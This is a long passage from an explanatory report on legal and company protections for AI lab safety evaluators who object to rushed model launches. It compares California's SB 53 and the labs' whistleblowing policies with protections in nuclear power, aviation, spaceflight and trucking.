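Her refusal to sign off, act (d), is still the riskiest. No French whistleblower provision clearly covers it, though the lab would have to convince a court that the refusal was a real and serious cause for dismissal. In London, she would have to persuade a tribunal that she reasonably believed Friday's launch was an imminent danger. A reasonable belief would not be enough in California. If the danger is real but distant, she may have no right to refuse in any of the three places.

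## What do the labs' own policies and contracts allow staff to say?

An AI lab can promise its staff more protection than the law requires, and it can also use contracts to keep them quiet where the law allows. These policies and contracts matter early because an employee worried about an upcoming launch usually goes to her manager or the company hotline well before she looks up the law.

### The channel that SB 53 requires

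Since January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to run an internal process through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the developer must then update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also share summaries every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report implicates.

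A monthly update doesn't help someone who objects two days before a launch. The quarterly report may matter more in the long run, because directors who read in it that managers are cutting tests can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try. The act requires only a "reasonable" process and does not define one, so a lab could put its own lawyers in charge, although their duty is to the company.

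Staff can use the reporting channel if they act in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to sue. This difference matters most to an evaluator who only fears what her unfinished tests would show. She should report the missing tests rather than her fear, and report them as a breach of the safety framework if the framework promises those tests.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and a much longer one in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company, including the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. They may report misconduct or an "AI safety concern", which need not involve a breach of the law or a minimum number of casualties. OpenAI's examples include failure to comply with its safety framework and "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes".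 The second example comes close to describing a rushed launch, though the policy does not mention deadlines or the time allowed for testing.

Under OpenAI's definition of good faith, an employee need only reasonably believe that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". This is far easier than showing a risk to more than 50 people, although requiring a reasonable belief sounds stricter than SB 53's rule for the anonymous channel.

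OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no time limit for handling an AI safety concern and states that the review is not a formal investigation. Its Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The policy does not provide for delaying a launch during the review.

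An evaluator at OpenAI whose managers have cut a promised test should report the cut as misconduct, which the company's policy defines to include violations of laws on the safe testing of AI, such as SB 53's rule on safety frameworks. The policy would then entitle her to an investigation, though 30 days would be too long to wait if the deadline were that Friday.

OpenAI forbids managers to dismiss, demote or isolate anyone for raising a concern, or to reduce their responsibilities. The ban doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could defend a bad review by describing it that way. The policy also protects a refusal to take part in misconduct, which helps an evaluator who won't sign a false statement that a test is complete. It offers less protection to one who only thinks the deadline is too early. OpenAI also asks staff to accept that disagreement alone does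 not mean something has gone wrong. That is reasonable, but a manager could quote it to anyone who objects to a schedule.

An employee probably could not enforce any of this in court. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. But it finds no binding language in the policy, and American technology companies usually reserve full discretion in their at-will contracts. The policy also omits the monthly updates and quarterly reports that SB 53 requires. OpenAI must still provide both, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect them.

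AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that more than nine in ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous, because most people start there. Even among people who received SEC awards, three-quarters had first tried to resolve the problem inside their company.

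### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI treats this as a partial policy because other internal rules cover other kinds of wrongdoing. Anthropic considers internal reports of such breaches legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not establish the legal basis for this.

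Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the framework. If managers cut a test that the framework promised, an evaluator could use the anonymous channel to object. If the framework didn't promise the test, her objection would probably belong in the general forum.

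Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and promises no retaliation against employees or its extended workforce. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot read.

Meta also told the institute that it was still developing a procedure for reports about AI. Staff would be able to report breaches of the company's safety framework or catastrophic dangers to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, anonymously if they chose. The institute collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. The act very likely covers Meta, in which case the company should have had an anonymous channel by January, though it may have been relying on its existing hotline.

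xAI has a policy but keeps it private. Asked why, it answered that the policy applies only to xAI employees, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). That is a poor reason, since the same is true of most staff policies and people considering a job there might want to read it. xAI does state publicly that employees can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

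### How outsiders score the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, rates each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria and averages the results. It drew most of the criteria from international guidelines and the EU whistleblower directive, and added some specific to AI. The earlier scores below come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

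| Lab | What outsiders can read | Score, late 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Whistleblowing policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short public statement | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The institute gives zero where it has no information, so a lab with a private policy can raise its score by describing that policy in the institute's survey. Google's score is based largely on such answers, which outsiders cannot check. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its score is based on what it said in 2025.

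Differences of a few tenths mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, for example, although the company's policy offers it.

One criterion is whether a company protects staff who report inadequate risk management, including "deployment pressure despite concerning levels of risk". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 10. But the criterion also covers monitoring and cybersecurity, so a company can get full marks without naming deadlines in its policy, as OpenAI did.

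According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, none of the five labs scored any points for measuring whether its reporting system works, and none publishes results such as the number of reports or their outcomes. By comparison, 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

AIWI also interviewed current and former lab staff and found that many did not know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using official channels. A former insider said managers were automatically told when someone took the whistleblowing training. This is weak evidence, because AIWI gives no figures for how common these views are and is campaigning for labs to publish their policies. Still, these concerns are a plausible reason for an evaluator to avoid the hotline.

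### Who can delay the launch?

Even a lab that handles a complaint well may have nobody independent with the power to act on it. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI because its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a launch without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn earlier promises to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold.

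The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 does not obviously change this. According to press reports, it commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which would by itself protect an employee who objects. The accord is also voluntary, so the employee could not enforce it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Vox reported that month that anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and some had only seven days to sign it.

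Altman responded that he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such a provision. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce their non-disparagement promises. A spokesperson later confirmed that the company had removed these terms from its departure process, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*.

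Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could still keep people quiet. Someone who wanted to write about a rushed launch after leaving would have had to risk much of what she had earned there, without knowing whether the company would carry out the threat. Kokotajlo took that risk with nearly $2 million at stake, but he may have been unusual.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, confidentiality and severance agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their claims that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards and could have faced penalties for taking concerns to federal regulators.

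Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the same month. Meta still enforces one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical memoir in 2025. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book because of her severance agreement. The Future of Life Institute cites Meta's enforcement of such an agreement as a reason to doubt that the company's written policy reflects its culture.

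### Which clauses does the law override?

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI whistleblowers made a similar allegation in 2024. The rule covers only communication with the SEC, so an evaluator would again need to connect a safety concern to investors.

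A federal statute, 18 USC 1833(b), gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This is useful to an evaluator because test results for an unreleased model are probably trade secrets, and she may need to show them to her lawyer before deciding what to do. But the immunity does not cover disclosures about a launch that is dangerous but legal. It also applies only to trade-secret law, so a lab might still try to sue her for breach of contract.

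SB 53 partly fills that gap by forbidding frontier developers to make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. For other staff, section 1102.5 forbids company rules that stop them from reporting lawbreaking to the government.

Since 2022, California has also required non-disparagement clauses in exit agreements to let employees disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, even publicly. Legislators were thinking mainly of harassment and discrimination. An evaluator could argue that skipping a test promised in the safety framework is such an act, but a court might not agree, and the lab could still protect its trade secrets.

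### Evaluators, journalists and the public

These rules generally do not let a current employee tell a journalist or an outside expert what she found in a test. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. In an appendix for the EU, the company acknowledges that EU law sometimes protects staff who go public. OpenAI could therefore dismiss an employee in San Francisco for a disclosure that would be legally protected if she worked in Paris.

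Labs want some of their staff to talk to outside evaluators such as METR. But METR is a private nonprofit, not a public authority, so giving it information is not a protected report under SB 53. An employee who briefs METR relies on her employer's permission. If the company later decides she told METR too much, California's whistleblower statutes probably won't help her, and she may never learn which disclosure it objected to. After his dismissal, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given him no details of what he had said to METR or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

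Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and argues that its technology has implications for US national security. A rival or a hostile government could copy a leaked model design, and nobody could undo the leak. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that after the dismissals, the company also said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. Safety staff benefit from that trust too, because managers who expect them to leak may not tell them about new models until shortly before launch, which would leave even less time for testing.

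Critics reply that the same secrecy lets a company decide what the public learns about its failures. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They also write that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. These examples are good evidence that outsiders need sources other than the company, but they don't show that what the dismissed researchers shared was harmless.

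The two sides could be closer, at least on deadlines. "The lab ran half of the tests it promised" reveals almost nothing about how a model works and would not help a rival build anything. A lab could let its staff say this to an approved evaluator while still forbidding them to discuss model designs, but OpenAI's policy contains no such exception.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Those contracts would be a good place to list what staff may share. Until a lab publishes such a list, an employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a shortened test should first get written permission that names the subject.

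## How do nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight protect safety objections made against a schedule?

If managers at an American nuclear plant cut a safety test short, an engineer can report it without permission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Her employer is forbidden to punish her for reporting it. If it does, the NRC can fine the company or suspend its licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar but narrower powers over aircraft manufacturers. NASA has no outside regulator for its own launches, and it created formal ways for staff to dissent after losing two space shuttles and their crews.

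### Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act

Congress added whistleblower protection to nuclear law in 1978. Six years later, after a run of complaints, the NRC had to remind plant operators that the rule existed. The protection is now in section 211 of the act. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, an employer may not punish an employee who:

- tells the employer about an alleged breach of nuclear safety law;
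- refuses to take part in an unlawful practice, once she has told the employer what is unlawful about it;
- testifies before Congress or in an official proceeding;
- starts, or helps with, a proceeding to enforce the law.

In 1992 Congress amended the statute to protect internal reports, settling a disagreement between two federal appeals courts. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), one court held that the statute already protected them, reasoning that inspectors could not do their work if employers were free to dismiss them for identifying problems. The other case involved Brown & Root, a contractor building the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, which had dismissed a quality-control inspector who reported defects to his own managers. A few months after *Mackowiak*, the second court ruled against him because he had not gone to the government. AI evaluators are in much the same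 position as these inspectors, because their job is also to find faults.

In *Pennsyl v. Catalytic* (1984), the Secretary of Labor held that a nuclear worker may refuse work she reasonably believes to be unsafe. She loses that protection once responsible managers have investigated and explained to her why the work is safe. This limited right is still useful before a deadline, because managers have to answer her before they can discipline her.

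An employee has 180 days to complain of retaliation to the Labor Department, which must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC must not delay dealing with a serious hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the employee loses, the NRC must not count the loss against her warning. No agency had a similar duty when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

Like California's general whistleblower statute, section 211 protects reports of illegality but not reports of a danger that breaks no law. This limit matters less in a nuclear plant because the NRC's rules and each plant's licence set out in detail what the operator must do. Hurrying a safety task often breaks one of those requirements, so an engineer who objects can usually name a breach.

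### How the NRC punishes retaliation

An employee who wins under section 211 can get her job back, along with lost pay and compensatory damages. The NRC can also fine a company for retaliation, or deny, suspend or revoke its licence, under section 50.7 of its *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The NRC (2007) later clarified that it could fine contractors and subcontractors too. It has an interest in punishing retaliation because engineers are one of its main sources of information, and they may stop reporting problems if they are afraid.

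Section 50.7 forbids any employment agreement or settlement that would discourage staff from reporting to the NRC or to their employer. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have been hard to reconcile with that rule. Plants must also display a notice of employees' rights where staff will see it on their way to or from work. A company may still discipline or dismiss a whistleblower for a legitimate reason.

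In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a policy statement on a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly, prioritize them properly and report back. The policy isn't binding. Its most practical suggestion is a holding period, in which a company keeps or restores an employee's pay and benefits while someone investigates the employee's claim of retaliation.

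The NRC has separate procedures for disagreements among its own staff. An employee who objects to a draft decision can refuse to concur and have her reasons attached to the file. After a decision, she can submit a "differing professional opinion". A panel that was not involved in the decision reviews the opinion, a senior manager answers in writing, and she can appeal. Plant employees cannot use these procedures, but they give the NRC's own engineers a way to object when the agency is under pressure to approve a restart.

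### Millstone

A case about a time-saving shortcut at the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut made the NRC take the work environment seriously. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found that the company was moving all of the reactor's fuel into the storage pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only about a third. Crews were also starting well before the required 250 hours of cooling had passed. Time magazine reported in March 1996 that this saved about two weeks at each refuelling, when replacement power cost the company $500,000 a day.

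Galatis spent more than a year trying to persuade his managers that the practice violated the plant's licence. He told Time that he faced subtle harassment and retaliation. In 1995 he and an activist group petitioned the NRC to suspend the licence. The NRC's inspector general then found that agency staff had known about the practice for years without treating it as a violation.

Galatis could show that the company was not following its licence. He had not necessarily found an accident about to happen, because other plants also moved all their fuel, and this can be done safely with enough cooling. An AI evaluator in California can make the same kind of argument about a safety framework.

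By the end of March 1996 all three Millstone reactors were out of service, and the NRC decided that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. An NRC review that year found that managers at Millstone had not tolerated dissent. In October the agency ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay for an independent team to monitor it. Millstone 3 restarted in 1998 and Millstone 2 in 1999, but Millstone 1 never did.

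Managers who had been saving two weeks ended up losing more than two years, an effect few fines could have had. But the NRC had the same powers during the years when its staff knew about the refuelling and did nothing. It acted only after an employee had risked his career and the press had taken an interest.

### AIR21 and aircraft manufacturers

The main whistleblower statute in aviation, known as AIR21, dates from 2000. An older version, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2015), named only airlines and their contractors, so an aircraft manufacturer could argue that its factory staff had no protection. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress extended the statute to manufacturers in the *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* (2020).

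The current version of the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, in the U.S. Code, protects an employee who tells her employer or the federal government about an alleged breach of an FAA rule or any federal law on aviation safety. It does not mention refusals. She has only 90 days to complain of retaliation to the Labor Department, which handles the case and must notify the FAA. The FAA can fine a company for disobeying an order to reinstate or compensate an employee, which is a weaker power than the NRC's.

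### Ed Pierson's warnings at Boeing

Ed Pierson, a 30-year US Navy veteran and senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned the company in the summer of 2018 that its schedule was exhausting the staff and endangering passengers. He told a House committee what happened in the *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019).

Late parts had disrupted work at Boeing's factory. The number of jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times the normal level, and often fewer than a tenth of planes rolled out on time. Boeing still raised production from 47 planes a month to 52, and planned to reach 57 in 2019. The factory did not have enough mechanics, electricians and technicians, so planned overtime more than doubled. Crews did jobs out of sequence, and executives questioned junior managers about delays in front of a hundred or more colleagues. Recorded quality problems rose by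 over 30%.

On 9 June Pierson bypassed several levels of management and emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing plane, and he recommended stopping the production line so that staff could recover and finish the planes safely. Campbell replied that safety and quality came before the schedule, but he did not respond to the recommendation. Pierson repeated it in person on 18 July and, by his account, Campbell said he couldn't do that. When Pierson answered that he had seen the military stop operations over less, Campbell told him, "The military isn't a profit-making organization."

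Campbell did promise to collect overtime figures and to have engineers check whether the conditions had created risks that customers should know about. Pierson put the promises in an email the next day. He retired on 1 August. As far as he knows, Boeing had not acted on any of the promises by then.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX built at Renton that summer crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December and spoke several times to its lawyers. On 14 February 2019 one of them replied that the company had seen nothing to suggest hidden safety problems. Pierson wrote to the board five days later. On 10 March, before he had an answer, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

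He then went to the authorities, with little more success. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, interviewed him in June but told him in August that his concerns fell outside its role. The FAA logged his September letter as a hotline report. His warnings got more attention in Congress. Members of the committee questioned Boeing's chief executive about them in October, according to BloombergQuint's *Retired Boeing Manager Will Testify on 737 Max Production Fears*. At the December hearing, they pressed the head of the FAA to review the warnings, FlightGlobal reported.

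Pierson may have been wrong about the crashes. Investigators mainly blamed the design of the flight-control software, which acted on false readings from a sensor. He suspected that factory conditions had produced faulty sensors, but Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the fatal flight was a second-hand part that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Later evidence better supports his warning about the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because Boeing's staff had left out four bolts, and the FAA then found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Renton and at a supplier's factory.

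Pierson retired by choice and does not allege retaliation, but his case is a good test of what AIR21 would cover now. His complaint about overtime identified no illegality, since the FAA had no limit on hours in aircraft factories, and he asked the committee to have the agency set one. His reports of missed inspections and ignored test procedures did describe possible violations, because a manufacturer must follow the quality system that the FAA has approved. No US regulator has to approve an AI lab's safety framework.

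Pierson also asked Congress to make Boeing get FAA approval before it raised production. The FAA took a similar step after the blowout by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. The cap was still in force in September 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025), and the FAA raised it to 42 the following month. The cap addressed the source of the pressure, which protecting individual employees could not have done.

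### Employees who certify planes for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its inspection and approval work to manufacturers' staff. More than 1,000 Boeing employees belong to a unit that does this work for the agency. Boeing pays them, but they may have to tell the company that a plane is not fit to deliver.

In 2020 the FAA alleged that Boeing managers had harassed members of the unit to make them inspect faster, threatened to replace them, and refused a promotion interview to a well-qualified manager who had reported undue pressure. It proposed a $1.25 million fine (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers*, 2020).

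Later that year Congress made interference with such employees unlawful in itself. The ban, in section 44742 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*), applies to supervisors at makers of large passenger and cargo planes. A supervisor who breaks it can face a personal fine. According to the text on FindLaw, interference includes threats, harassment and berating meant to influence the employee's decision, as well as giving her other duties that conflict with her work for the FAA.

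The rule on conflicting duties could cover a manager who gives an inspector so much other work that she has no time to inspect properly. If so, it comes closer than any other statute in these industries to protecting the time needed for a safety check. The employee must promptly report interference to a designated company office, which must investigate and forward the report to the FAA.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed a further $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, mostly for quality violations. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had decided that the plane did not meet the standards. The FAA treated this pressure as an offence against its own authority. An evaluator who refuses to approve Friday's launch would be in the same position, but with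 only her employer's authority behind her.

### The 2024 expert panel

The 2020 reform also required an independent review of Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024) found that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against members of the unit by moving them out of the design engineers' chain of command, but that managers could still punish them through pay and furlough rankings.

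Some members who had raised concerns said their managers began to treat them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for. The supervisor who set an engineer's pay also took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA. The public cases at AI labs don't include quiet reprisals like these, and the panel learned of them only because Congress had told it to ask.

Employees outside the unit also feared retaliation. A manager could end up investigating a safety report from someone whose pay and promotions he decided, and the panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report. Staff did not trust Boeing's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded or resolved the concerns raised this way.

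The FAA panel also reviewed Boeing's executive pay and found that product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing and overruled members of the unit without consulting them. A right to object protects safety much less if the company can get more senior managers to overrule the objection.

The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including one that Boeing create an investigation process independent enough for staff to trust.

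### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was far colder than for any previous launch, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued the case on a conference call, and the company recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the seals had flown.

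The Thiokol engineers' evidence was incomplete. The worst leak had happened on the coldest flight, but gas had also got past a seal on a warm one. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to being given a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his position, and the managers recommended launching without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven on board.

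Boisjoly later told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that NASA had wanted the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, although contractors usually had to prove it safe. An AI evaluator with an unfinished test faces the same problem. Cutting her test short weakens her objection if she has to prove that the model is dangerous. If the lab has to prove the model safe, the missing results count against releasing it.

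Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice-president in Utah signed it instead and faxed it. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. It also described the pressure on the whole programme, which had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year.

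After McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened, Thiokol took away much of their responsibility. The commission's chairman publicly criticised the company, and members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly said that managers kept him away from NASA and that colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave that summer and never returned to the company. He sued, but a federal court dismissed his claims in 1988.

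No federal whistleblower statute covered them at the time. Today 10 USC 4701 bars NASA and Defense Department contractors from punishing an employee for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to the government or to a manager responsible for handling misconduct. An AI lab that sells its models to the Defense Department is also a contractor, so its staff may be able to use this law, though a court might require the danger to be connected to the contract.

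### NASA's technical authority and formal dissent

NASA did not solve the problem after Challenger. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing during the flight, but managers refused. The accident investigation board found that a target date for completing part of the space station had put pressure on the shuttle programme. It recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

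NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their staff work alongside each project but do not depend on the project manager for their position or funding. They must agree to any decision that leaves a safety risk, and the people who will bear that risk, such as astronauts, must also consent.

Anyone on a project who disagrees with a decision can choose to support it anyway or to raise a formal dissent. NASA's rules for formal dissent work as follows:

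1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, and each sets out its position, reasons and recommendation.
2. The document goes to the next level of management and of the technical authority.
3. If they can't resolve it, it goes higher, if necessary up to NASA's administrator.
4. If time is short, the two sides can present the dispute orally and complete the paperwork afterwards.

The second step would have helped Challenger's engineers most, because their objection would have reached higher management along with the recommendation. But a dissent does not automatically pause the schedule. A project manager may proceed at risk while the dispute continues, as long as the technical authority at the next level knows.

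NASA launched the shuttle Discovery in July 2006 over the written objections of its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor. Both had voted against flying because foam might again break off. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch, partly because a delay would have crowded more flights into the years before the shuttle's retirement. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely. Both men kept their jobs, and Scolese later became acting administrator. They were among the most senior people at NASA, so their case is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would have fared.

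### Which protections need a licence?

A nuclear operator needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor, and Boeing needs the FAA's to deliver a plane. No US agency has to approve an AI model before its release. That difference rules out some of these protections at American labs, but not all.

| Protection | Example | Does it need a licence? | Nearest equivalent for AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can stop the work | Millstone's reactors; Boeing's production cap | Yes | None in the US; the EU can order a recall |
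| A safety regulator that punishes retaliation | NRC fines | No, though the threat to a licence makes it stronger | California's Labor Commissioner, who has no role in AI safety |
| A named person who may say no | Boeing's certification unit; NASA's technical authorities | At Boeing, yes; at NASA, no | Whatever the lab chooses to set up |
| A written dissent that goes to senior leaders | NASA; the NRC's own staff | No | Quarterly summaries of reports under SB 53 |

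A regulator that licenses a plant or plane has its own reason to want employees' safety reports, because it will share the blame for an accident. California's Attorney General does not approve AI models, so he has less at stake when an employee reports a problem with one. But a licensing regulator can be slow or too close to the companies it oversees, as Galatis and Pierson both found, and an agency can't certify AI models until someone decides what a safe model is.

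Giving a named person the authority to refuse a release is easier to arrange. A lab could give its head of testing a separate budget, bar product managers from setting her pay, and require her signature for release. It would also have to stop managers from finding someone else to sign, as Thiokol's managers did. The lab could still abolish the post when it became inconvenient, whereas Boeing cannot abolish the FAA's standards. A legislature could prevent that by requiring the post and forbidding interference with it, without creating a licence.

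The written dissent would burden a lab least. SB 53's quarterly summaries come too late for most launches. Under a rule like NASA's, an evaluator who won't sign off on a shortened test would instead write one page with the manager who set the date. They would list the experiments they agree are missing, and each would explain why they would or would not launch. Someone with no stake in the launch date would have to read the page before the launch.

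## In which industries may a tired or hurried worker refuse to go on?

A truck driver in the United States who becomes too tired to drive safely may pull over and sleep, and the company may not punish her for delivering late. Railway staff, airline pilots, nuclear plant operators and some nurses have comparable protections. Most of these rules both limit hours or fatigue, which gives workers a rule to cite, and protect their right to stop. An AI lab evaluator in California has no useful limit on her hours and only a narrow right to refuse work.

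### Truck drivers

Federal rules allow the driver of a goods truck to drive for up to 11 hours a day, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, and then require 10 hours off. The 11-hour limit survived a court challenge in 2013, according to ISHN's *Trucking HOS regulation survives legal challenge* (2013).

A truck driver may be exhausted long before she reaches the legal limit on driving hours, so 49 CFR 392.3 forbids her to drive when she is too tired to do so safely or is likely to become that tired. It also forbids the company to "require or permit" it. Section 392.6 of eCFR's *Title 49* forbids a company to schedule a run so tightly that the driver would have to speed. This rule regulates the deadline, and it is easy to apply because the minimum time can be calculated. A 600-mile run on roads with a 65 mph limit takes more than nine hours, but nobody has set a comparable minimum for testing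 an AI model.

The right to stop is in 49 USC 31105, part of the Surface Transportation Assistance Act. According to the text in OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, a company may not punish a driver who refuses to drive because:

- driving would break a federal safety rule; or
- she reasonably fears serious injury to herself or the public because of the vehicle's hazardous condition, and has asked the company to correct it without success.

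On the first ground, the driver must prove an actual breach, according to decisions collected in the US Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ STAA Whistleblower Digest*, which makes it as strict as California's rule on refusals. The second ground requires only a reasonable belief, and the department's Administrative Review Board, which decides appeals, has interpreted a vehicle's "condition" to include an exhausted driver.

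The statute also protects a driver who records her hours accurately. She has 180 days to complain of retaliation, and can win her job back, lost pay and damages, including up to $250,000 in punitive damages. An employment contract cannot waive these rights. They also cover mechanics, freight handlers and independent contractors who drive.

Truck drivers face pressure from customers as well as employers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking, and its *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015) forbade shippers, receivers and brokers to coerce drivers into breaking safety rules. FMCSA's *FAQs* (2026) list three elements of coercion under this rule, 49 CFR 390.6: someone asks for a task that would break a safety rule, the driver objects, and the other party threatens or punishes her. A threat counts as coercion even if she refuses the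 load and nothing happens to her. She has 90 days to complain to the agency. No such rule applies to an investor or business customer who presses an AI lab to launch early.

### A nap at half past midnight

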